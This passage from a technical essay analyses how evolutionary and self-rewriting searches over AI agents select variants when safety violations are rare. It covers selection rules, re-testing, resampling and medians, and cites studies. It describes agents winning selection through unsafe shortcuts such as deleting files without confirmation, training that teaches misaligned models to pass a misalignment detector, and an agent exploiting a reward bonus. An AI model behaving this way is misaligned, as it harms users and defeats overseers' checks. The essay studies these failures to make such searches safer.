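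Ben-Haim asks where these distributions should come from. For task scores, they can come from earlier results. Hu and Tang took theirs from a pilot run with many held-out questions. Most rewrites after the first made performance worse, so the right prior put the expected effect of a new rewrite below zero. There is much less data on violations. The 4,000 trials in the running example should contain about 22 violations, enough for a fair estimate of the average rate. To learn whether variants differ, the tester would look for variants with two or more violations. The example's mixed population would produce about 1.7 such variants on average, and a population in which every variant had a rate of 0.55% would produce about 1.1. The tester can't reliably distinguish these populations from a single search, and so can't use it to determine how strongly to shrink each variant's measured rate toward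 the average.

### When the task score breaks the tie

With about 180 variants tied at zero violations, the task score is the natural tie-breaker. Using it is harmless if safety and task performance are unrelated, but dangerous if the behaviour that causes violations also helps with the task. For example, an agent that skips a confirmation step before deleting files will finish more tasks within the time limit and occasionally delete the wrong files.

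Suppose that in the running example all the 1% variants take such a shortcut and the 0.1% variants do not. Suppose also that measured task scores follow a bell curve in each group, and that the shortcut raises the average score by one standard deviation. The search then picks the highest scorer from about 82 variants that take the shortcut and 98 that do not. The winner takes the shortcut about 94% of the time, or about 77% of the time if the shortcut raises the average by only half a standard deviation.

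Picking at random from all 200 variants would give an average violation rate of 0.55%. Requiring a clean safety record and then picking the variant with the best task score gives a rate of about 0.94%. The safety test removes 18 of the 100 variants with the shortcut, and the other 82 then have an advantage on task score. Adding more variants raises the rate further, because the best score then lies further out in the tail, where the higher average score of variants with the shortcut matters more.

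Nothing in the log of such a search would look wrong, because the selected variant has the highest task score and no recorded violations. The next generation still inherits the variant's shortcut.

### Different selection rules reward different risks

Ranking by average score is only one way to choose parents. In *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization*, Goschin, Littman and Ackley (2011) used a dice game called Die4 to show that the selection rule can determine which variant takes over when scores are random. A player rolls a six-sided die as many times as they like and adds up the results, but a 4 ends the game with a score of zero. Each variant is a target total at which the player stops, so a higher target offers more points but a greater risk of scoring zero.

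The experiment started with a mix of targets 10, 16 and 22, and each variant played one game per generation. Target 22 took over when the top-scoring 10% became parents, but the cautious target 10 took over when the top half did. *Proportional selection*, which gives each variant a chance of reproducing in proportion to its score, mostly favoured target 16.

The pattern can be explained mathematically for a very large population without mutation. Proportional selection favours the variant with the highest average score. *Truncation selection*, which keeps a fixed top fraction, favours the variant with the highest score at the cut-off percentile. Keeping the top 10% rewards a high 90th percentile, and keeping the top half rewards a high median. *Tournament selection*, which compares small random groups and keeps the best of each, may have no stable favourite. Target 16 beats target 10 in 53.5%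 of head-to-head games, target 10 beats target 22 in 54.8%, and target 22 beats target 16 in 50.4%, so the population can cycle among them.

Strict truncation is the most worrying of these rules when violations are rare. Suppose that a violation sets a trial's score to zero and happens in 1% of trials. With one trial per variant and the top 10% kept, the cut-off for the risky variant falls at the 89.9th percentile of its violation-free scores instead of the 90th. The violations barely reduce its chance of selection, and a shortcut that slightly raises its good scores will more than make up for them. Averaging 20 trials before selection doesn't fix this, because 82% of those averages include no violations.

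Proportional selection counts every violation, but only by as much as the violation lowers the score. If a shortcut raises the ordinary score by 2% and brings a 1% chance of scoring zero, its average is 1.02 × 0.99, or about 1.01 times the safe variant's average, so selection favours the shortcut. A larger penalty would change the result, but it would have to take the score below zero, and proportional selection can't use negative scores unless the designer rescales them.

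Small populations follow the theory less closely. In a version of the game with 64 possible targets, truncation that kept the top 10% needed more than 1,000 variants to settle on the predicted target, and its results were very noisy with fewer than 400. When it kept the top half, 200 variants were usually enough.

### Filtering with a test and optimising against it

An imperfect safety test can still be useful if it only rejects variants and does not shape them. Matt MacDermott makes this argument about training AI systems. Suppose that 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned AI, meaning one that really has the intended goals. A test passes 90% of the aligned AIs and 10% of the misaligned ones. If the developer tries ideas at random until one AI passes, then

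chance that it is aligned = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

Now suppose the developer instead penalises failing the test during training, and a small change would make any misaligned AI pass. Training will tend to find that change, so nearly every AI passes and the chance that the resulting AI is aligned drops back to about 10%. MacDermott concludes that a misalignment detector is useful for checking finished models but that training against it is doomed.

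The benefit of filtering depends on how common good candidates are and how well the test separates them from bad ones. MacDermott accepts this objection and gives the numbers: if only 1% of AIs are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the chance to just 2%. In terms of odds, the rule is:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of good candidates / pass rate of bad ones)

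MacDermott's test multiplies the odds that a variant is safe by 9, while 20 clean trials in the running example multiply them by 1.2. Matching the test would take about 243 clean trials per variant. That many would raise the chance that a variant is safe from 50% to 90%, but if only 1 variant in 100 were safe to begin with, they would raise it from 1% to just 8%.

A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that using a test only to filter candidates isn't always better than training on it. Training on a test may weaken the test but also make good candidates more common, and the result depends on which effect is larger. The reply also questions the assumption that attempts are independent. The same people usually produce all the candidates with the same methods, so each failure should lower confidence in the rest.

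Evolutionary search starts as filtering and becomes more like optimisation. The first generation of variants is created before any testing, so a pass is as informative as the formula implies. Later variants descend from those that passed. A mutation that prevents violations only in the tested scenarios survives as easily as one that prevents them everywhere, and it will turn up more often if it is easier to find. MacDermott notes that ordinary validation has some of this problem too, because developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next.

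### Two searches that tested their winners again

McAndrews (2026), in *Feedback Over Form*, evolved pipelines in which small language models write code, run it against tests and repair it. Each generation had 20 pipelines, and the search scored each one once on 25 problems, so one lucky solution raised a pipeline's score by four percentage points. One search produced a pipeline that solved 22 of its 25 problems (88%), and another produced one that solved 21 (84%). On the full set of 164 problems, averaged over five runs, the first solved 57%, slightly fewer than the second, which solved 60%.

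Luck can account for much of the drop. At a true success rate of 60%, the noise on 25 problems is about 10 points, so the best score among 20 equally good pipelines would be about 18 points too high. Some of the rest may come from the choice of problems, because the first search did not balance its subsets for difficulty.

McAndrews also compared single runs on all 164 problems with the five-run averages, and the averages were 5–7% lower. The evolved champion fell from 106 solved problems to 98.2. The other three pipelines, all built by hand, fell by similar amounts. Selection by the evolutionary search can't explain their drops, so the 5–7% is better evidence that single runs are misleading than a measurement of the winner's curse.

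Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for bonus rewards that help an agent learn to solve small grid-world puzzles. The agent received bonuses for generic events such as seeing something new or picking up an object. Metoyer ran two searches, one using CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that gradually concentrates its proposals around earlier successes, and one drawing candidates at random. Each search tried 120 candidates and scored them by the agent's average success rate during training, using three training runs on each of two tasks. Metoyer then retested the top three candidates from each search with ten new runs per task.

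| Search | Score during search | Score on retest |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random | 0.510 | 0.619 |

The scores of all three CMA-ES finalists fell on retesting, as expected from the winner's curse. But the random-search finalists also had the best of 120 noisy scores, and all three of their scores rose. Metoyer suggests the retests may have differed in difficulty because the two groups used different random seeds, the numbers that set the chance events in a run. Differences between processors added more noise. Metoyer tested neither explanation. Finalists from the same search shared seeds, so three falls or three rises are weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

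A later evaluation supports the explanation based on seeds. Metoyer took the best retested reward from each search and ran both on the same 20 new seeds per task. Averaged over the two tasks, the CMA-ES reward scored 0.593, almost the same as on its retest. The random-search reward scored 0.581, so its rise from 0.610 to 0.632 on retest did not last. The curse may also have affected CMA-ES more because its later candidates resembled one another, and luck more often determines which candidate scores highest when they are nearly equal.

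Metoyer also gave the agent a free action that reset its internal needs, which triggered the bonus without any progress on the task. On one puzzle, the average success rate with the CMA-ES reward fell from 0.829 to 0.136. The action had not existed during the search, so no candidate had scored lower for being open to this exploit.

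## How luck builds up over generations

An elitist search stores its incumbent's score and compares each new variant's score with it. If luck inflated the stored score, the error affects all later comparisons. The incumbent also becomes a parent, and its children inherit its real weaknesses but not the luck that inflated its score.

Suppose an agent with a true pass rate of 50% passes 14 of its 20 trials and becomes the incumbent with a score of 70%. Most of its children will score near 50% and look like failed mutations. A rival with a true pass rate of 60% must pass at least 15 of 20 trials to replace it, which happens 13% of the time. The chance that five such rivals all fail to replace the incumbent is about 51%.

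Unsafe behaviour can persist in a similar way. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) followed successive versions of self-improving agents on tasks where some actions were unauthorised. It attributes lasting failures to two mechanisms, "historical eligibility" and "keep-after-rejection". The second term fits the case of a flawed incumbent, which stays in place when its child is rejected.

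### Keeping, repeating or pooling the score

*Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) distinguishes two ways to handle a variant's score. With *single-evaluation*, the search scores a variant once and reuses the result. With *re-evaluation*, it scores the variant again whenever it needs the score. If each generation compares one incumbent with one child, re-evaluation doubles the number of trials. A third option is to re-test the incumbent and pool the new trials with the old ones.

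In the example above, re-evaluation gives the 60% rival about a 68% chance of outscoring the incumbent, up from 13%. Pooling corrects the error more slowly. If the incumbent's next 20 trials match its true rate, its pooled score falls to 60%, and the rival's chance rises to 42%. After four such re-tests, the pooled score is 54% and the rival's chance is 76%.

A clean record is different because no rival can have fewer than zero violations. If the search keeps old scores and replaces the current variant only when a rival has fewer recorded violations, the first variant with a clean record is never replaced. If the search also accepts ties, almost any child can replace it.

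Re-testing can reveal violations that earlier trials missed. Over ten further rounds of 20 trials, an incumbent with a violation rate of 1% has an 87% chance of at least one violation, compared with 18% for an incumbent with a rate of 0.1%. If the search uses only the latest round, a violation no longer counts once the next round is clean. Pooling all rounds keeps the violation in the record, but a newcomer with 20 clean trials then outranks an incumbent with one violation in 200. Ranking by the 95% upper bound on the violation rate instead of the raw rate puts the incumbent ahead, because its bound is 2.35% and the newcomer's is 13.9%.

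### Ten clean rounds in a row

In the running example, the 1% variants made up about 45% of the variants with clean records after 20 trials. Suppose instead that each of the 200 variants must stay clean through ten fresh rounds of 20 trials, or 200 trials in all. A 1% variant has a 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, chance of doing so, and a 0.1% variant has an 82% chance. About 13 of the 100 worse variants and 82 of the 100 better ones survive, so the 1% variants fall to about 14% of the survivors. The survivors' average violation rate is 0.23%, compared with 0.51% after a single round.

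This is a real improvement, but it is expensive. Even if the search drops each variant after its first round with a violation, it needs about 27,800 trials instead of 4,000. The cost rises from about $25,000 to about $170,000. The test also discards 18 of the 100 safer variants.

Re-testing only the incumbent costs about $120 a generation, but it finds the problem late. An incumbent that behaves unsafely in 1% of runs lasts 5.5 rounds on average before it is exposed. By then it may have several generations of descendants, and removing it from the archive doesn't remove the flaw from them.

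The ten rounds help only if their test cases are fresh and can reach the inputs that cause failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that a long run of successes can't by itself show that the tests reach those inputs.

### Why a child needs its own trials

A child can't inherit its parent's clean record, though that would save many trials, because those trials tested the parent's program and mutation is meant to change that program.

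Suppose that one mutation in 20 introduces a fault that causes a violation in 1% of trials, and that the search tests each child 20 times and breeds only from those with no violations. After ten generations, a line of descent has a 34% chance of carrying at least one such fault, compared with 40% if there were no safety tests. The log for this line contains 200 trials without a violation, which would give an upper bound of 1.5% on the violation rate if they all came from one variant. But a fault from the latest mutation could have caused a violation in only the last 20 trials.

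Small losses can add up without any one generation looking alarming. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose compliance with safety rules falls by 1% per generation. After 50 generations, its compliance has fallen by about 40%, since 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.6. The 1% rate is an illustration, not a measurement, and real losses need not be steady.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) measured a decline in the safety of agents that store and reuse past experience. All the stored experience came from harmless tasks, but the success rate of attacks on the agents rose sharply in the early steps and stayed high, and no model returned to its initial level of safety. These agents changed through their memories, not through selection among mutants, but the result still shows that a safety test of an early version can become outdated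 even when nobody has added anything harmful.

Engineers face the same problem when they redesign a product. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) warns that an estimate adjusts more slowly to the new system's failure rate when there are more data on the old one. Suppose a child has a true violation rate of 5% and commits one violation in its first 20 trials. With a uniform prior, the estimated rate from its own record is 9.1%. Adding its parent's 200 clean trials lowers the estimate to 0.9%, less than a fifth of the true rate. The paper recommends estimating how much the redesign is likely to have changed the failure rate, which takes expert judgement.

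Past failures should be treated differently from past successes. When a program fails a reliability test, the tester may fix the fault and restart the count. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is more cautious to keep the whole record and assume the fix changed nothing. Suppose the only violation came in the 100th trial and the goal is a 95% upper bound of 1%. Restarting the count requires 299 clean trials, while keeping the record requires 373 clean trials after the violation. The same reasoning applies to a child whose mutation supposedly removed its parent's fault.

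### When ignoring the noise works better

The examples so far favour re-testing, but one theoretical result is a counterexample. In *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, Antipov and Doerr (2025) analysed the basic single-incumbent algorithm, in which a child that ties replaces its parent, on strings of n bits. Their test problem, LeadingOnes, counts the ones before the first zero, so 11010 scores 2. They studied *prior noise*, which alters the string before it is scored. In the simplest version, each mutation flips one random bit. With probability q, the noise also flips one random bit in the copy used for scoring, but leaves the stored string unchanged.

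If the algorithm never re-evaluates its incumbent, the expected number of steps to find the best string and score it correctly is at most

(1 + q)n² / (1 − q)² + 3q / (2(1 − q))

For 100 bits, the bound is 10,000 steps without noise and about 60,000 when noise affects half of all evaluations. Even with that much noise, the running time grows only with the square of the number of bits, n. With re-evaluation, the algorithm tolerates far less noise. Sudholt studied that version in *Analysing the Robustness of Evolutionary Algorithms to Noise* (2018), and Antipov and Doerr use his result for comparison. He showed that the running time exceeds any fixed power of n once the noise rate grows faster than log n / n², which is about 0.0005 for 100 bits.

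The reason is that the search can correct an inflated score by finding a string that truly has that score. Under this noise, a falsely high score is the true score of a string one bit away. Each step has a chance of at most q/n of accepting such a score. Each later step then has a (1 − q)/n chance of making the right one-bit change and scoring the new string without noise. A mistake therefore lasts about n/(1 − q) steps on average, but mistakes are rare enough to slow the search only by a constant factor.

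Re-evaluation can also cause the search to lose a good parent, because noise can make the parent look bad for one step and let a worse child replace it. Near the best string, most mutations are harmful, so worse children are common and the search keeps losing progress.

Antipov and Doerr also ran both versions on strings of up to 512 bits, with noise that flipped one bit per evaluation on average, which is stronger than their proof covers. Without re-evaluation, all but one of the runs found the best string within the time limit, and the exception needed about 1.4 times the limit. With re-evaluation, the average best score on 512-bit strings was below 10% of the maximum.

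They expect the result to extend to other problems, but an algorithm modelled on ant colonies is already an exception, because it essentially can't find shortest paths with random travel times unless it re-evaluates. Sudholt's paper also describes Friedrich and colleagues' result that a simple algorithm with several parents fails when extreme Gaussian noise is added to the score.

The protection is unlikely to carry over to rare violations, because it depends on lucky scores being hard to match. On LeadingOnes, a child usually needs real improvement to match an inflated score. But a child with a 1% violation rate matches a clean record 82% of the time, so the stored score does little to guide the search towards safer variants.

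A small calculation shows what happens instead. Suppose that mutations turn a 0.1% variant into a 1% variant ten times as often as they do the reverse. The search tests each child 20 times, keeps the incumbent's clean record, and accepts any child that ties. In the long run, changes in the two directions balance:

share of safer × 10 × 0.82 = share of less safe × 1 × 0.98

The incumbent is a 0.1% variant about 11% of the time, only slightly more than the 9% expected with no testing. Re-testing the incumbent every generation barely changes this figure, because most comparisons still end in a tie.

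If the search re-tests both variants but replaces the incumbent only when the child has strictly fewer violations, the long-run share of 0.1% variants rises to about 52%, but the search changes very slowly. If one mutation in ten is harmful and one in a hundred repairs the fault, a 1% incumbent waits about 560 generations for a safer replacement. Accepting ties shortens that wait to about 100 generations, but a 0.1% incumbent then lasts only about 12 generations instead of about 600. When violations are rare, how the search handles ties can matter more than whether it re-tests.

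### Lucky entries in an archive

An archive can preserve many lucky variants at once. MAP-Elites, a widely used archive method, divides possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best-scoring variant in each. For a walking robot, a cell might represent how much time each foot spends on the ground. A new variant enters if its cell is empty or it outscores the variant already there.

Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully (2022), in *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains*, describe two ways luck can damage the archive. A lucky high score can displace a better variant, and an unusual trial can put a variant in the wrong cell. *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity* (2024) gives the example of a controller that makes a robot walk only 1% of the time. If the robot happens to walk in the single trial, the archive keeps the controller.

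Engebraaten, Moen and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms*, measured the second kind of damage. They evolved controllers for simulated drone swarms that explored an area, maintained a radio network and located a transmitter at the same time. Performance on these tasks determined each controller's cell. The score came directly from the controller's settings and contained no noise, so luck could affect only the choice of cell.

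| Trials per controller during evolution | Controllers in the archive | Left after 100 trials each | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,937 | 700 | 24% |
| 5 | 1,957 | 724 | 37% |
| 10 | 1,841 | 743 | 40% |

Many controllers moved into occupied cells when re-tested, so the archives shrank. Ten trials per controller made the original archive more accurate but left only 43 more controllers than a single trial did. The re-tested archives don't fairly estimate what a search with 100 trials per controller would find, because nobody searched further to fill the empty cells.

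The figures also suggest that the search favours unreliable variants. A controller whose behaviour varies widely is more likely to land in a hard-to-reach cell, where it faces little competition. Engebraaten and colleagues noticed that controllers at the edge of the archive were often at the edge of their own range of behaviour.

In *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, Flageat and Cully (2023) compared several remedies on a simulated arm and three walking robots. They gave each method the same number of trials per generation and judged the final archives by testing every variant 512 more times. On one walking task, plain MAP-Elites ended with a worse archive than a version that proposed only random variants. Its repeated small mutations had given it many chances at a lucky score.

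Testing every newcomer several times before entry was less successful than expected. It did worse than plain MAP-Elites with the smallest budget, and on two tasks its archives were no better than those of plain MAP-Elites. Flageat and Cully suggest that strict entry tests stop exploration. Early gaits are often unreliable, but some lead to reliable ones, and a search that rejects them never breeds from them.

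Their alternative, Archive-sampling, admits new variants after one trial, then re-tests the whole archive once per generation and pools the results. Each cell also holds a few reserves in case its best variant moves to another cell. A new variant with one lucky trial can still displace a well-tested one, so a second version gives new variants as many trials as the typical archive member has had. Both versions beat every other method on the hardest task, a four-legged robot in three dimensions. Deep-Grid did best on the other three tasks. It keeps several variants per cell and lets new ones replace any of them, regardless of score.

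*Extract-QD Framework* (2025) points out that re-testing the whole archive is practical only if the archive is small. Flageat and Cully ran thousands of simulated trials in parallel on graphics processors, which is impossible with agent trials at $6 each.

Re-testing is also less effective for safety, because it detects rare successes far more reliably than rare faults. A controller that walks in only 1% of trials has a 99% chance of failing a single re-test, but an agent that misbehaves in 1% of trials has only a 1% chance of being caught by one.

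The case for admitting unreliable variants is also weaker when the fault is a safety violation. A search may only be able to reach a steady gait through an unsteady one. An agent that sometimes deletes the wrong files could also lead to better ones, but its descendants may inherit that behaviour along with the useful parts.

### What happens when a loop reuses its questions

Luck also builds up in Hu and Tang's self-rewriting loops, which reuse the same selection questions for up to 20 generations. In each generation, the model sees four examples of its mistakes and then writes four new versions. The loop adopts the best new version if it beats the current one, a rule called *greedy acceptance*.

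All four rewrites face the same incumbent on the same questions, so they share its error:

error in measured gain = error in rewrite's score − error in incumbent's score

The incumbent's error averages zero on fresh questions but tends to be positive on reused ones, because the incumbent was selected for its score on them. If that score is 14 points too high, a rewrite that is truly 5 points better and scored without error appears 9 points worse. Hu and Tang call this possible effect *lock-in*. It is weaker when rewrites resemble the incumbent enough to share its error.

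To test the consequences, they wrote down five hypotheses and a plan before starting the main runs. The runs used small Qwen2.5 models on three tasks: sorting questions by the type of answer they need (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). They tried nine combinations of acceptance rule and question count in four settings, with eight runs of each. The examples of mistakes came from a separate pool, so the number of selection questions affected only the measurement. They finished the analysis script ten minutes after the runs began, when 16 of 336 had ended, which was a small departure from good practice.

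With 16 selection questions, the final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on the held-out questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77. After subtracting the starting instruction's own error, the overstatement grew over the generations:

| Selection questions | Generations 1–3 | Generations 4–10 | Generations 11–20 |
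|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.6 points | 11.8 points | 13.6 points |
| 64 | 3.6 points | 5.9 points | 7.2 points |
| 256 | 0.0 points | 0.7 points | 1.7 points |

On TREC, increasing the set from 16 to 256 questions raised the instruction's true gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one, but on GSM8K a larger set brought no clear improvement. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the loops' measured gain was 12.5 points, while true accuracy fell by 0.6.

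The evidence for lock-in is suggestive. With 16 questions, when a change replaced an incumbent that had itself been selected, its gain was overstated by 5.2 points on average, about half the 9.7 points expected with fresh questions. In the exploratory runs, only 1.7% of rewrites from generations 11 to 20 beat the incumbent on the reused questions, while 16% did on the held-out ones. But most of the apparent improvements on the held-out questions were smaller than 1.8 points, which is about the measurement error, so the loops may have missed little of value.

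In one exploratory comparison, Hu and Tang drew new questions every generation. The loops adopted twice as many changes, and the true gain fell from 21.3 to 14.4 points. As on LeadingOnes, re-evaluating the incumbent made it easier for worse variants to replace it. The comparison had only three runs per condition, and the runs with new questions also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from.

Two stricter acceptance rules improved single decisions on fresh questions, mainly by accepting fewer changes, but did not appear to improve whole runs. The first required the winner on half the questions to beat the incumbent on the other half too. The second, the *pilot-calibrated gate*, used earlier runs to estimate how good new rewrites usually were. Over whole runs with 16 questions, the first rule ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance and the second 2.1 points below, though neither difference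 was statistically significant. A conventional significance test did clearly worse on TREC, losing 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger.

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found a similar trade-off in other self-improving agents. Safeguards cut the share of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2% but raised the share of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. Lasting damage also tended to concentrate in a few runs, so the average could improve while some agents became much worse. For safety, halving the harmful updates may well be worth the missed improvements, and accuracy alone doesn't account for this.

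Hu and Tang also found the overstatement in the prompt optimiser GEPA and in MIPROv2, which proposes a fixed set of instructions and searches among them. They ran both with a more recent model, Qwen3.5-4B, and compared the gain on the selection questions with the gain on held-out questions. GEPA's figures are for the same budget of 1,000 scored answers.

| Optimiser and task | Reported / true gain, 16 questions | Reported / true gain, 256 questions |
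|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 / 19.2 | 15.9 / 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 / 1.2 | 2.9 / 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 / −0.9 | 1.0 / −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 / 5.8 | 12.1 / 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 / −1.6 | 2.5 / 0.1 |

For GEPA, the larger set of 256 questions made the reported gain more accurate but did not improve the resulting prompt. At this budget, runs with 256 questions had produced only about three candidates, while runs with 16 had included about ten times as much rewriting. Extending the runs to 2,250 scored answers did not change the pattern. MIPROv2 had the same instructions to choose from with either set, and the larger set doubled its true gain on TREC but took 16 times as much evaluation.

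Hu and Tang corrected much of the error in the reported gain with a final check, scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 questions that had played no part in selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop had used to compare candidates. The check removed the average bias and reduced the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points.

Detecting rare violations would take many more trials, because a final variant with a 1% violation rate has a 53% chance of showing no violations in 64 fresh trials.

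## Resampling and the choice between more variants and more trials

The obvious remedy for missed violations is to test every variant more. With a fixed budget, though, extra trials for one variant leave fewer for the others. Liu, Fairbank and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal resampling for the noisy OneMax problem*, analyse a simple search with resampling:

1. Start with a random variant as the incumbent.
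2. Copy it and make one random change.
3. Run r trials of the incumbent and r trials of the child, and average each set.
4. Optionally, pool the incumbent's new trials with its earlier ones.
5. Replace the incumbent if the child's average is at least as good.
6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Each pass costs 2r trials. If a search tests every variant once, in a single batch, the cost is simpler:

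number of variants × trials per variant = evaluation budget

### Two ways to spend 4,000 trials

The running example's 4,000 trials would also cover 20 variants with 200 trials each. The table compares this split with the original one, again with equal numbers of 1% and 0.1% variants. In the last two rows, true pass rates again average 50% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the search picks the variant with the highest measured pass rate.

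| | 200 variants × 20 trials | 20 variants × 200 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching a given 1% variant | 18% | 87% |
| Expected number of clean records | 180 | 9.5 |
| Share of 1% variants among them | 45% | 14% |
| Average violation rate among them | 0.51% | 0.23% |
| Winner's true lead in pass rate, if scores were exact | 8.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Winner's true lead, with scores from these trials | 2.1 points | 3.6 points |

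The narrower search is much better on safety. Its clean variants are as safe as those that survived ten rounds of testing in the earlier example, and took about a seventh as many trials to find. Testing fewer variants would lower the pass rate by 2.6 points if scores were exact. But scores from 20 trials are so noisy that the broad search can't identify its best variants, so the narrower search has the higher pass rate too.

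This second advantage depends on how much the variants differ. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner's true lead is greatest at about 16 variants with 250 trials each. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the best split is about 75 variants with just over 50 trials each, because good variants then stand out after fewer trials.

For safety alone, the best split in this example uses even fewer variants. If the search picks the variant with the fewest violations, testing 10 variants with 400 trials each gives about a 97% chance of picking one with a 0.1% violation rate. With 4 variants and 1,000 trials each, the chance falls to about 94%, because one time in 16 all four variants are from the worse half.

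When safe variants are rare, the broad search is more likely to include one but can still be less likely to select one. Suppose that only one variant in 100 has the 0.1% rate. The broad search then has an 87% chance of including at least one such variant, compared with 18% for the narrow search. But a random choice among the clean records gives a safe variant only about 1.2% of the time in the broad search and 5.5% in the narrow one.

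These figures assume that all variants are tested in one batch. An evolutionary search also needs enough generations to build one improvement on another, and 20 variants allow only five generations of four. Both designs give every variant the same number of trials, but a search can instead drop some variants part-way through testing.

### When repeated trials pay for themselves

Liu and colleagues studied the trade-off on *OneMax*, a test problem in which a string of n bits scores one point for each 1. They added bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of one point, as large as the effect of changing one bit. If r is the number of trials for each string and the search does not pool old scores, the chance of ranking parent and child correctly is

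a = ½ + ½ erf(√r / 2)

where erf is the error function, a standard way of writing bell-curve probabilities. This gives 76% for one trial and 98.7% for ten.

Their formulas also explain why long strings need more repeats. If a string has i ones, a random change adds a one with probability (n − i)/n and removes one with probability i/n. The search accepts the good changes with probability a and the bad ones with probability 1 − a, so gains and losses balance when

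(n − i) × a = i × (1 − a), which gives i/n = a

With one trial per string, the search therefore hovers around 76% ones. With 10 bits, it soon reaches all ones by chance, but with 1,000 bits it would hover around 760 ones and be very unlikely to reach 1,000.

The measured evaluation counts fit this account. On 10 bits, the search needed about 205 evaluations on average with one trial per string and 611 with ten, so repeating trials only increased the total. On 1,000 bits, runs with five or fewer repeats failed to reach the best string within ten million evaluations, even when the search pooled the incumbent's scores.

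Noise can occasionally help. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* proves that it speeds up the search on a deceptive problem, where better scores lead away from the best string. Using extra trials to remove the noise would be counterproductive on such a problem.

### When more averaging makes things worse

Theorists study how the number of evaluations grows with the string length n. *Polynomial* growth is no faster than some fixed power of n, while *exponential* growth soon makes a problem impractical to solve. In *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails*, Qian, Bian and colleagues (2018) review cases in which averaging repeated evaluations reduces exponential growth to polynomial. One is OneMax with noise that often flips a random bit before scoring. The basic single-incumbent search takes more than polynomial time, but averaging 4n³ evaluations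 per string makes it polynomial. For 100 bits that is four million evaluations of every string, so the theorem is no guide to a practical budget. Another proof they cite needs only three repeats.

One result concerns LeadingOnes, which counts the ones before the first zero in a bit string. When the noise flips one bit in every evaluation, the running time is exponential without repeats, polynomial with about 4n⁴ log n / 15 repeats, and exponential again with n⁵ or more.

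Averaging more trials can make selection worse, as a three-bit example shows. Each string's score is its number of leading 1s, but noise flips one random bit before scoring. The best string, 111, becomes 011, 101 or 110, so it scores 0, 1 or 2, with an average of 1. The worse string 110 becomes 010, 100 or 111, so it scores 0, 1 or 3, with an average of 4/3. As the number of repeats grows, the measured averages approach these values, and the search ranks 110 above 111 more reliably. With a moderate number of repeats, the averages still vary enough for the search to find 111 and accept it.

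On a second problem, resampling fails however many repeats are used. The noise replaces a OneMax score f with 2n − f half the time, so every string has the same average score, n. A search with about 3 log n parents still succeeds, because it discards its best string only if that string looks worse than all the others. Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova (2024), in *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise*, call this noise "quite artificial" and doubt that such results extend to more realistic kinds.

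Averaging repeated trials removes only errors that cancel out. If a judge raises more false alarms for a cautious agent that explains its refusals than for a reckless one that stays silent, extra trials will make the wrong ranking more certain.

### Why the median hides rare violations

A single extreme reading can move an average a long way but usually barely moves the *median*, the middle value when the results are in order. *On the Robustness of Median Sampling in Noisy Evolutionary Optimization* (Bian, Qian and Yu, 2019) proves that using the median can reduce the running time from exponential to polynomial on a OneMax problem where the mean fails for any number of repeats, because a small share of huge false scores pulls the averages in the wrong direction. The paper also describes a result by Doerr and Sutton for noise with very heavy tails, where the median succeeds in polynomial time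 and the mean does not.

The median works when it rises with the true score. Bian and colleagues construct a counterexample in which a OneMax string with z zeros, fewer than half of its n bits, scores z/2 with probability 2/3 and 2(n − z) with probability 1/3. For 100 bits:

| Zeros in the string | Usual score | Occasional score | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 160 | 10 | 60 |
| 10 (better) | 5 | 180 | 5 | 63.3 |

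The better string has the higher mean but the lower median. A search that compares strings by the mean of n³ evaluations takes polynomial time here, while one that uses the median takes exponential time.

Rare violations are an extreme case of the same problem. If a violation counts as 1 and a safe trial as 0, the true median is 0 for any violation rate below 50%. If a variant misbehaves in 20% of its trials, the median of 21 trials is still 0 about 99.9% of the time, and adding trials makes this more likely. Subtracting a large penalty from the task score doesn't help either, because the size of a rare outlier doesn't affect the median, whether it comes from a penalty or a faulty sensor reading.

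A search can still use the median for task scores, but it needs to count violations separately. On the AIBO robots, taking the median score from three trials would have filtered out a single bad distance reading.

### Averaging without repeats

Resampling is also called *explicit averaging*. In *implicit averaging*, a search tests many related variants once each and relies on the measurement errors to cancel out across the population.

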